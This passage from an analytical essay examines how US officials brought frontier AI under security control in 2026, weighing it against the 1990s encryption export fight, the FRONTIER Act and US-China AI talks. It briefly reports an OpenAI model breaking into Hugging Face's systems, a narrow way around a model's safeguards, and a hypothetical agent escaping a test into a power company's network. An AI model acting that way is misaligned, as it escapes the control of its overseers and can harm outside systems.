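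### How control can grow through routine

The Paris School argues that security spreads through officials' daily work. If so, the review system gives those officials several ways to gain control of AI without banning a model.

Early access lets government reviewers raise concerns before anyone else outside the lab has seen the model. They can act on a concern by delaying the release, without refusing it. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months, so a model that waits 30 days loses about a quarter of a doubling period, in which a competitor may catch up. The lab therefore has good reason to change whatever the reviewers dislike, even if neither side calls the change a condition of release.

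Classification makes these decisions hard to challenge. Outside scientists who suspect the threshold is too low can't say so with any authority, because they don't know what it is. Over time, people with security clearances become the only recognised experts, and Congress has to rely on them to judge their own work.

Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, made a similar criticism from a legal perspective within a week of the order's signing, arguing that it rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which officials intervened case by case without clear rules.

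The Paris School's account fits the framework better than it fits the events of June. Routine requires trained staff and settled procedures, and the government had neither. Khan complained that it had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. Cabinet members made that month's decisions in reaction to alarming news, which is closer to improvisation than to bureaucracy. The framework could make such decisions routine, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it has without knowing how many models labs have submitted, how long each review took, and what the labs changed as a result.

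### Leicht's ratchet

In *Locked Down*, an essay from early August 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls himself an optimistic fatalist. He believes that securitization of frontier AI is coming because the risks are real and states are powerful, but that people can still influence its form.

He describes a ratchet that starts when an incident frightens an official with little background in technology policy, such as Bessent, whom small banks had alerted to the hacking threat. The official asks the labs whether a release is safe. They can honestly offer only probabilities, for instance that a thief would probably need some time to copy a model's abilities. An intelligence officer or an anxious politician finds this unsatisfying and imposes a restriction. The government softens it after protests, but part of it remains, and the next incident adds another restriction.

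Leicht gives several reasons why the labs won't stop government review of new models. They depend on huge data centres and heavy investment, which the government could disrupt, and the government depends on them for its technological lead and a rising stock market. They comply with informal requests because they fear something worse, so nobody tests whether the government could legally compel them. Some of their leaders are frightened of what they are building and may be glad to share the responsibility. Anthropic, which Leicht considers the leading developer, takes security risks seriously, and the libertarians who would otherwise defend a private company against the state dislike Anthropic.

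Intelligence agencies, above all the NSA, and political appointees are likely to gain power. Advanced AI could then help them keep it, for example by monitoring how other people use powerful chips. Leicht wants to spread this power among more institutions because he thinks a direct campaign against securitization would fail.

The order's history supports him. Sacks and his allies fought the draft and won a short postponement and a cut from 90 days to 30, but the review survived. The June controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days and led to a commitment to work with the government on later releases. GPT-5.6 reached the public twelve days after its limited preview, but by then a major lab had accepted that it should wait for permission.

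Leicht's ratchet claim is hard to test because almost any event fits it. A new restriction counts as tightening, and a withdrawn one counts as the softening he expected. His more specific predictions are a better test. He predicts that developers will have to ask the government before they release models, infrastructure companies before they host them, and multinationals before they export weights. By October there was good evidence only for the first of these.

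Open-weight models offer another test of the ratchet. The August framework expressly exempts them, but *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on the day of the briefing officials told companies they were considering extending it to these models. If the exemption ends after an alarming incident, Leicht will have been right about the case where he expected the hardest fight. If it survives several such incidents, then alarming incidents do not always lead to tighter controls.

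Some events of the autumn pointed away from tighter government control. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government intent on tightly controlling AI would be unlikely to start by asking companies to supervise themselves, although it could use their promises against them later.

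Leicht's claim about who benefits also needs some adjustment. The NSA's director can decide which models are covered, but officials from several agencies carry out the review, and CAISI, a civilian body that Leicht had thought nearly defunct, has regained a role. The largest labs also benefit because, although they accept more supervision, they were heard before the rules were final, while smaller competitors learned about the rules from the press.

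### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October after meeting the companies' leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to use it, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

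Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Anthropic will therefore be reporting its failures to the official who wrote the March memo calling it "a hostile party". This supports Leicht's fear of political appointees at least as much as his fear of intelligence professionals.

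The leaders warned the companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Yet a White House account of the first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of the models themselves. Putting these subjects under an intelligence chief merges them in the way Didier Bigo observed among European security officials. However, Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which is an unusual way for a security agency to begin.

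### When the measures come before the speech

In securitization theory, speech usually comes first, then acceptance, then measures. The American government almost reversed this order in 2026. It issued the review order and the export controls in June and the framework in August. In mid-September Trump seemed to rule out securitizing AI when he called the fear that it could destroy humanity a "hoax". In October he created a task force whose name suggested that the matter was grave. A researcher who relied on presidential speeches would therefore date the securitization of AI four months too late.

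Part of the apparent contradiction comes from treating two threats as one. Trump called the risk of human extinction a "hoax", while the June order was about hackers and foreign thieves. A president can accept securitization on behalf of the state without accepting it on behalf of humanity. The two positions fit together, because an official who thinks AI itself is harmless will worry mainly about who else might get it.

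The persuasion may also have come from other speakers. Anthropic publicly warned in April that it had built a model too dangerous to release, and it had the standing to give such a warning. The banks gave Bessent a similar one. On this reading, the labs were the securitizing actors and a few cabinet members were the audience, which fits the theory's order of events. But Anthropic had asked for caution with one model, and nobody has shown that it or the banks told officials that the nation's survival was at stake.

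Juha Vuori's work on China suggests a purpose for the later speeches. He lists justifying past measures and controlling subordinates among the uses of security language, and the October warning to the labs fits the second. Officials had already shown in June that they could keep a model off the market, so they could speak sternly without proposing a rule.

This weakens the assumption that a measure must wait for a speech, though speech is still useful as evidence. The labs complied, and the courts have so far ruled only on the separate dispute over Anthropic's designation. Congress, the audience with the clearest right to refuse, has not had to vote. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move the review of frontier models to a civilian framework. She argues that this work belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". A debate on the bill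 would oblige officials to explain in public what they fear, which they have not yet done.

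## Encryption exports in the 1990s and how a technology can leave security control

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By 2000 the government had dropped almost all its limits on selling strong encryption abroad. Leicht calls this perhaps the most obvious case of modern states failing to control a technology. Most of the factors that led the government to lift these limits also apply to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, but far fewer apply to the closed models that the large labs run in data centres.

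### Ways out of security politics

Bourbeau and Vuori, in *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization*, summarise three ways Wæver proposed to desecuritize an issue. People can avoid talking about it in terms of security, as when a government treats biased hiring software as a matter for employment law. If the issue already counts as a security matter, they can respond in ways that don't make others feel less secure. For example, a government worried about theft of model weights could guard its own data centres without threatening a rival's. They can also move the issue back into normal politics, perhaps by replacing confidential letters to AI labs with a public law.

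Lene Hansen, in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), identified four forms of desecuritization in how researchers had used the term. In the first, change through stabilisation, the parties stop treating an issue as a matter of security while the larger conflict continues. This is the form Wæver had in mind during Cold War détente. Hungary and its neighbours arguably handled the issue of Hungarian minorities this way after the Cold War. The calm depended on both sides continuing to accommodate each other, and tension with Slovakia rose in 2011 as Hungary gave citizenship to ethnic Hungarians abroad.

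In replacement, a new threat takes the place of the old one. Turkey stopped treating Syria and Iran as security problems as it began to treat northern Iraq as one. The political theorist Andreas Behnke thinks something like this must always happen, because a community needs an enemy to define itself against.

In rearticulation, the parties go further and settle the grievance behind the threat. Denmark and the German states fought two wars over their borderlands in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side turned the border into an ordinary political question, and today hardly anyone argues about it.

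Silencing is the form of desecuritization that most people would not want. After Sierra Leone's civil war, officials saw male ex-fighters as a danger to the peace and funded programmes to reintegrate them. They described women who had fought as victims or camp followers, so the women missed out on the money and attention.

Deliberately taking an issue off the security agenda raises a logical problem. An official who announces that something is no longer a threat keeps it on the agenda by discussing whether it is one. Wæver accepted this, and Hansen concludes that there is strictly no such thing as a "desecurity" speech act. Behnke went further, concluding that an issue can only fade away. President Trump ran into the problem when he called the fear of human extinction from AI a "hoax", because journalists had to repeat the fear to report the denial.

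The objection holds for announcements, but governments have other options. Officials can start talking about trade or jobs instead, and can repeal a rule without declaring the danger over. Bourbeau and Vuori cite several studies in which politicians made active moves like these. They add that people can also act early to keep an issue off the security agenda. Parts of AI policy are still off that agenda. Of the twenty-five American texts in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, two used neither threat nor risk language, and one of those was a 2024 State Department statement.

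### How encryption became exportable

For most of the twentieth century, advanced encryption belonged largely to governments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public key cryptography, in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will open it, so two strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

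According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by the time Bill Clinton took office in 1993 there was an established fear that encryption would create "an ungoverned space beyond the state's reach". At home, the White House fought its spread by proposing the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government with a copy of each chip's key. Engineers, companies and civil liberties groups opposed the plan, as *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system, which ended the project.

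The US government limited the length of the encryption keys used in exported software. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys in its export version. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann had already cast doubt on these limits. In 1991 he released PGP, a free encryption program, and it was soon on the internet, where foreigners could copy it. Customs spent about three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

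Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995. He argued that making people register encryption code as though it were a weapon violated their freedom of speech, and Zimmermann later gave a declaration in his support. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech. That December she ruled that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

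Just before the December ruling, the government moved non-military encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's export rules. But Commerce still required licences, and Patel ruled against the new regulations in 1997. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, and Judge Fletcher called the regulations "a prepublication licensing scheme". Officials had also offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they kept keys that the government could use, but dropped the offer under pressure from industry and public interest groups.

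In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all export restrictions on retail encryption products of any key length. The new rules of January 2000 also loosened control of open-source code. Bernstein thought they were still too strict, but Patel ruled in 2003 that he no longer had standing to sue.

### What freed it

The spread of encryption software beyond anyone's control weakened the case for the export rules, but it cannot have ended them by itself, because they lasted more than eight years after PGP was released. Commercial pressure probably did more. By the mid-1990s, experts projected that American companies would lose billions of dollars, and foreign buyers could get good encryption from foreign sellers. The rules therefore cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from many of the people officials worried about, an argument that could persuade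 even people who did not care about civil liberties.

The courts' contribution is harder to judge. Bernstein won most of the important rulings before 2000, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. It had also changed them just before the December 1996 ruling. The timing suggests that officials wanted to avoid a final defeat, though industry was pressing them throughout. Bernstein's choice of a constitutional argument certainly mattered, because, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) explained, courts almost never review export licensing decisions unless someone claims a violation of constitutional rights.

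Campaigners also offered a rival account of security. Officials wanted to protect the state's ability to eavesdrop, while campaigners wanted to protect people using the network, who needed encryption to bank and shop. Contrary to Wæver's advice to stop speaking of security, campaigners spoke of it constantly and asked whose security the rules served. Online commerce made this argument persuasive to people who had never heard of Bernstein. Kehl and colleagues give the campaign much of the credit, but they were writing in 2015 to oppose new limits on encryption and had reason to view it favorably.

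Encryption's release from security control comes closest to Hansen's rearticulation, except that nobody settled the original grievance, since police and spies still wanted to read messages. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that the NSA had been working to weaken internet security directly. The next year James Comey, the director of the FBI, complained that encrypted phones let people "place themselves beyond the law", and the FBI later tried to force Apple to unlock a suspect's iPhone. A bill in Congress to give encryption firmer protection attracted strong support in the late 1990s, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015), but it never became law.

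### Open-weight and closed models

| What helped free encryption | Open-weight models | Closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies nobody could recall | Yes, once someone posts the weights | Only after a theft or a leak |
| Sellers who wanted the rules gone | Many developers and investors | Large labs want quick approval, and can live with review |
| Someone willing to sue | Possibly a researcher or a small company | Labs, though they have a lot to lose |
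| An account in which users need the technology for protection | Defenders can run and adapt the model themselves | Defenders can use it if the lab and the government let them |

Open-weight models resemble PGP most closely, and the leading ones are Chinese, so American export rules cannot stop their release. But running a large model takes far more computing power than running PGP did. Officials can discourage cloud companies from hosting these models, or make the models harder for federal agencies to buy, and Leicht expects them to do both. Such pressure will matter less as dangerous abilities reach models that run on ordinary computers.

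Officials eventually gave up trying to control encryption, but they may not give up on open models, even if they lose control of them. Encryption hides what people do, whereas an AI model can do things for them, including breaking into a hospital's computers. Officials came to accept Fable 5 partly because Anthropic demonstrated its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove safeguards like these. Leicht accepts that open models may help people defend software but doubts that this argument will persuade officials, especially once they are worried about engineered viruses. A hospital can use a model to fix its software in an afternoon, but it can't protect its patients from a virus that way.

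Closed models are much easier to control because they depend on data centres that officials can find. The labs are also easier to pressure than Zimmermann and Bernstein were, because they have federal contracts to lose and investors to reassure. Labs can still resist, as Anthropic has by suing. But the big labs learned about the August review framework before their smaller competitors did. Software exporters in the 1990s had no comparable advantage to protect, which made them more dependable opponents of the rules.

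Secrecy is another obstacle. A scientist outside the government could test the Clipper Chip and publish its flaws, but the tests that decide which AI models need review are classified. Hansen points out that if officials can keep information from the public, people may never campaign for a change they would have wanted. Security practices that have become routine are even harder to reverse, because nobody makes a public claim that opponents could dispute.

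Lawsuits might make some of this public, but the Bernstein case offers only modest encouragement. In June 2026 the government withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's models a week after a customer sued, so the rules again changed before a court could rule on whether they were lawful. A lab would also struggle to rely on Patel's reasoning, because people write and read source code, while model weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote. A judge could easily decide that weights are not speech.

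### Domestic routes back to ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest moving AI out of security control by first treating it as a risk. Governments would stop approaching AI as a contest with an enemy and start managing its dangers through safety rules. As the rules became familiar, AI would become an ordinary subject of policy. The two authors admit that risk management can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves. The approach also requires trust between governments and rules that keep up with the technology without emergency measures.

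The encryption case is a reason for caution about the middle stage, because companies spent another three years under licensing after the move to the Commerce Department. The American review of new AI models already uses the language of risk, but outsiders still can't read its rules. Describing AI in terms of risks instead of threats will do little for ordinary politics unless people can see the rules and argue about them.

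The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make much of this public. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an annual independent audit. The plan would have to cover the developer's decisions about using a model internally, which the current pre-release review largely misses. For companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, licensed organisations independent of the AI industry would also assess whether the precautions were good enough.

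The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is the language of ordinary politics, because regulators routinely weigh risks against benefits when they approve drugs, while someone defending national survival would not usually offer to weigh it against benefits.

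A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules under the normal procedure, in which agencies publish a draft and take comments. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a "risk-based framework" but also quotes another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, calling the situation "a four-alarm fire".

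Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for licensing independent assessors instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. The bill is less flexible about its computing threshold, which the under secretary could raise but not lower, so it would miss a dangerous model if developers learned to build one with less computing power. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill would do little about military use.

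Industry groups objected to the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. The bill would also override state laws that place new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. This is awkward because IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the draft's central idea, independent audits, to a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed. Replacing an unpublished federal framework with a public law would make debate in Washington more open but leave fewer matters for states to decide. In September the bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

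Leicht supports the bill and wants Congress to pass something quickly, even if waiting would produce a better law. Congress tends to give the executive more power when it legislates after a disaster, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks. He also hopes for an alliance between people who fear AI and people who want it sooner, since both have reason not to trust intelligence agencies with control over it.

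He also proposes building expertise outside those agencies. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research examined what had gone wrong. If such groups become better than the NSA at testing models, officials will find it harder to argue that only people with security clearances can do the work. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers and an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but doesn't regulate airlines.

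Outside evaluators would still need access to the models, and a government that classifies the important findings could shut them out. Leicht's preference for civilian agencies also has a weakness: civilian officials are easier for Congress to question, but they can also use secret emergency measures. The letter that took Fable 5 offline came from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency.

### If the danger is real

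Some dangers may be too serious to leave to ordinary politics. If a lab discovered on a Friday that its new model could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, officials would need to stop the release before Monday, with no time for public comment. Hansen quotes Wæver as allowing that responsibility will occasionally require securitization "in order to block the worst". A president who returned AI to ordinary politics by refusing to discuss loss of control would be keeping the danger out of public debate, and everyone exposed to it would have to hope he was right.

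Paul Roe reached a related conclusion about ethnic minorities in *Securitization and minority rights* (2004). He argued that some concern for security is part of what keeps a minority distinct, so it may be better to manage the issue than to try to transform it. This reasoning does not fully apply to AI, which has no identity to preserve. But managing is still a sensible aim, because the worst uses of AI will remain dangerous however people talk about them.

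The FRONTIER Act would put an emergency power inside an ordinary law to manage the danger. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk reports penalties of up to $10 million and ten years in prison for disobeying. This would give a great deal of power to the official whose department shut down Fable 5, but he would have to use it under a definition that Congress had debated and anyone could read. The virus would plainly meet that definition, but the fault in Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a narrow way around a model's safeguards, might not. The company could at least argue that in terms a judge could check.

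## The 2026 AI talks between the United States and China

The FRONTIER Act would change how Washington controls American AI labs, but it would not remove competition with China, which officials often cite as a reason for that control. In 2026 the two governments held their first official AI talks in more than two years. They agreed in writing to keep talking and to open a channel for AI incidents. President Trump later spoke of "joint guardrails", but most claims of wider agreement come from one side's account of what the other accepted.

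### What the governments said and what they wrote

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The previous round, in May 2024, produced no major agreements, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares it to "setting up the table".

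The new talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

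Four days later, Xi visited the White House. That morning, Trump had written that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Standing next to Trump, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

The governments then published almost identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange of views, and a channel for incidents. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Yet the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

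On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

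Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day, in a television interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second rule is weaker, because it would allow an AI system to choose targets by itself in a skirmish not considered major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

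| Claim | Who made it | Written down? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue, with another round due by or in November | Both governments | Yes, in both September statements |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Yes, in both September statements |
| A shared name, "super intelligence" | The White House | The Chinese statement has "AI" |
| "Guardrails" | Trump, in Shenzhen | No published terms |
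| AI "always under human control" | Xi, in September and November | Yes, but as Xi's own view |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent | In no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America |

China's account of the Shenzhen meeting separates what Xi wanted from what the two countries agreed. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. According to the report, the two countries agreed to draw up further steps towards a relationship of "strategic stability".

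### Détente, shared fear or rivalry

One way to understand the talks is to compare them with Cold War détente, which Wæver viewed as desecuritization. Although the armies and the rivalry remained, West Germany reassured the Eastern regimes, partly by accepting Europe's borders in practice. This made it harder for an East German official to argue that Western newspapers had to be banned to protect the state's existence.

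A détente over AI would work in a similar way. Washington would convince Beijing that it did not mean to hold back China's whole economy, and Beijing would convince Washington that a Chinese chatbot was a product rather than a weapon. Officials could then treat chip sales as an ordinary trade dispute, like soybeans. Having trade negotiators lead the talks fits this account fairly well, since bargaining is their job.

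Some of the language also echoes nuclear arms control. At the September summit the two sides agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In arms control, that phrase means a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

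The incident channel is weaker evidence of détente than it seems, because two governments can open such a line while each still considers the other its main enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because they feared an accidental war.

Humanity securitization would mean both governments accepted AI itself as a threat to everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the New York talks, urged them toward this view. It called loss of control a potentially existential threat and asked the two sides to discuss slowing frontier development. It proposed an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing down, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two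 presidents.

The governments agreed to set up a phone line or a similar channel, and set a date for another exchange. Their September statements on AI contain no definition of a threat, no commitment to publish research and no mention of slowing down. On 8 September, Bessent had already dismissed the idea of a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

The think tank's best argument for Chinese cooperation is that the Communist Party would want limits on AI to protect itself, more than to protect humanity. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule, and Beijing probably thinks a hurried American lab is more likely than a Chinese one to release it. Sears contrasted securitization on behalf of humanity with securitization against a rival, but a state can also fear the technology as a threat to itself. That fear could still lead to useful restraint, so the limits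 governments accept are better evidence than their speeches about humankind.

The remaining reading is that the talks continue national securitization by diplomatic means, with each government trying to restrict the other while keeping its own freedom to develop AI. Bessent spoke this way after Shenzhen when he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In a post before the New York talks, quoted by the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television similarly said that Washington should investigate its own companies, naming Anthropic, before asking China to restrict releases.

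### Testing the three readings

Friendly words cost little, and all three readings can explain them. These four kinds of evidence separate the readings better:

| What to look at | If desecuritization | If humanity securitization | If national securitization | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about the other country's AI | A competitor's product | A source of danger to both countries, like one's own AI | A weapon or stolen property | Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" the day after Shenzhen |
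| Chip controls | Officials drop some security restrictions | Officials exchange access for safety limits | Officials tighten them | Washington tightened them three days before Shenzhen |
| Limits on a government's own labs | Looser, as the rival becomes less alarming | Both sides accept limits that cost them something | Mostly limits that keep technology from the rival | No joint limits announced |
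| Use of the incident channel | Routine contact | Governments disclose their own labs' failures | Governments complain about each other's attacks | No reported use |

The chip controls do not rule out desecuritization, since Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc throughout détente. Officials may also have issued the new rule in response to smuggling, with little thought for the summit. The Commerce Department acted during a scandal over the American chipmaker Nvidia, whose advanced chips had reached China despite the controls. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) recounts that the rule came out during the eleven days when Nvidia's chief executive was out of the job.

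Limits on a government's own labs are the most useful test, because a government gives up more by slowing its own best lab than by restricting its rival. The American review of new models and China's controls on what its models may publish both predate the talks. Neither government has announced a new limit in return for one from the other.

On this evidence, the talks are best described so far as national securitization continued through diplomacy. They also show a little détente, because the leaders meet often and have promised to manage crises. The case for humanity securitization rests on Xi's sentence about human control and on undefined guardrails from the US president, who had recently called the fear of extinction a "hoax".

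The leaders could have agreed to more in private, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over American missiles in Turkey in 1962. But Trump and Bessent have been keen to announce unwritten agreements, so they probably aren't hiding a large one.

### Can the talks survive the rivalry?

Before the talks began, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, saw contradictions on both sides (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development as a strategic threat, she wrote, and Beijing wanted technical talks but had not published an agenda, so American officials were shaping the agenda. Xiao also wrote that distrust was spreading to ordinary products. For example, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database reported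 a backdoor in the model.

Xiao's strongest argument for talking concerns accidents. If an American lab's AI agent broke out of a test and into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might have a few hours to decide whether it was a software failure or an attack. If they guessed wrong and retaliated, American officials would see an attack on their own side. Xiao proposed starting with named emergency contacts in each government, and thought the best chance of early cooperation was on misuse by terrorists and criminals, which both governments can want to prevent without trusting each other.

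Sceptics doubt that a channel can do much by itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Whoever answers an urgent call in Beijing or Washington would need to understand the fault and have the authority to act on it. Xiao made the related point that most people who understand frontier models work outside government, while officials have the power to manage a crisis.

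The rivalry also extends to other countries. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. The Trump administration has its own partnership on AI supply chains, called Pax Silica. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led body, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported. If governments come to see safety rules as a way for one bloc to hold back the other, the talks will be much harder to extend.

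Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow technical problems and discussing export controls separately. There is some precedent for this in the two countries' talks on military safety at sea, which Godek and Elmgren discuss in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They find that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

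Keeping chips out of the discussion will be hard, though, because looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The Chinese television post also asked both sides to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". In Wæver's terms, this is a request for partial desecuritization, which would keep dangerous abilities on the security agenda and take most trade off it. The request is sensible, but the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a model that breaks into banks, and American and Chinese officials will often disagree about whether a chip sale is a security threat or ordinary trade.

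Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The controls of 16 November went against that advice, but Xi still met Trump three days later. This is modest evidence that the talks can survive the rivalry, at least while they require so little of either side. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. The next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

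### What has changed for the labs

The September statements do not require any AI lab to change its behaviour. Computing power has become harder for Chinese labs to get, because the November controls also cover chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best they could buy under licence, and Bessent said few had ordered it.

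The incident channel could eventually affect what labs disclose. Governments will depend on companies to report failures, and in the United States those reports are due to go through the early-warning system that Emil Michael is building. Neither government has said which incidents it would pass on. A lab might be less willing to report a break-in if it expected Chinese officials to learn about its weaknesses, so the channel needs rules on what the US government may share.

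American officials had also raised the idea of asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. Nine days after the New York talks, six American companies signed Trump's accord on policing themselves. The accord resembles what officials had considered asking of American labs, but no Chinese lab signed it, and there is no evidence that it resulted from the talks.

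The talks have not eased secrecy either, since neither government promised in September to open its tests to the other's experts.

The large American labs had asked for much more. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, that urged Washington to support international efforts to pace frontier development. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for governments to check whether they were keeping their promises to each other. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. The labs have commercial reasons to favor strict rules, which well-funded companies can meet most easily, but a mutual slowdown would also hurt them.

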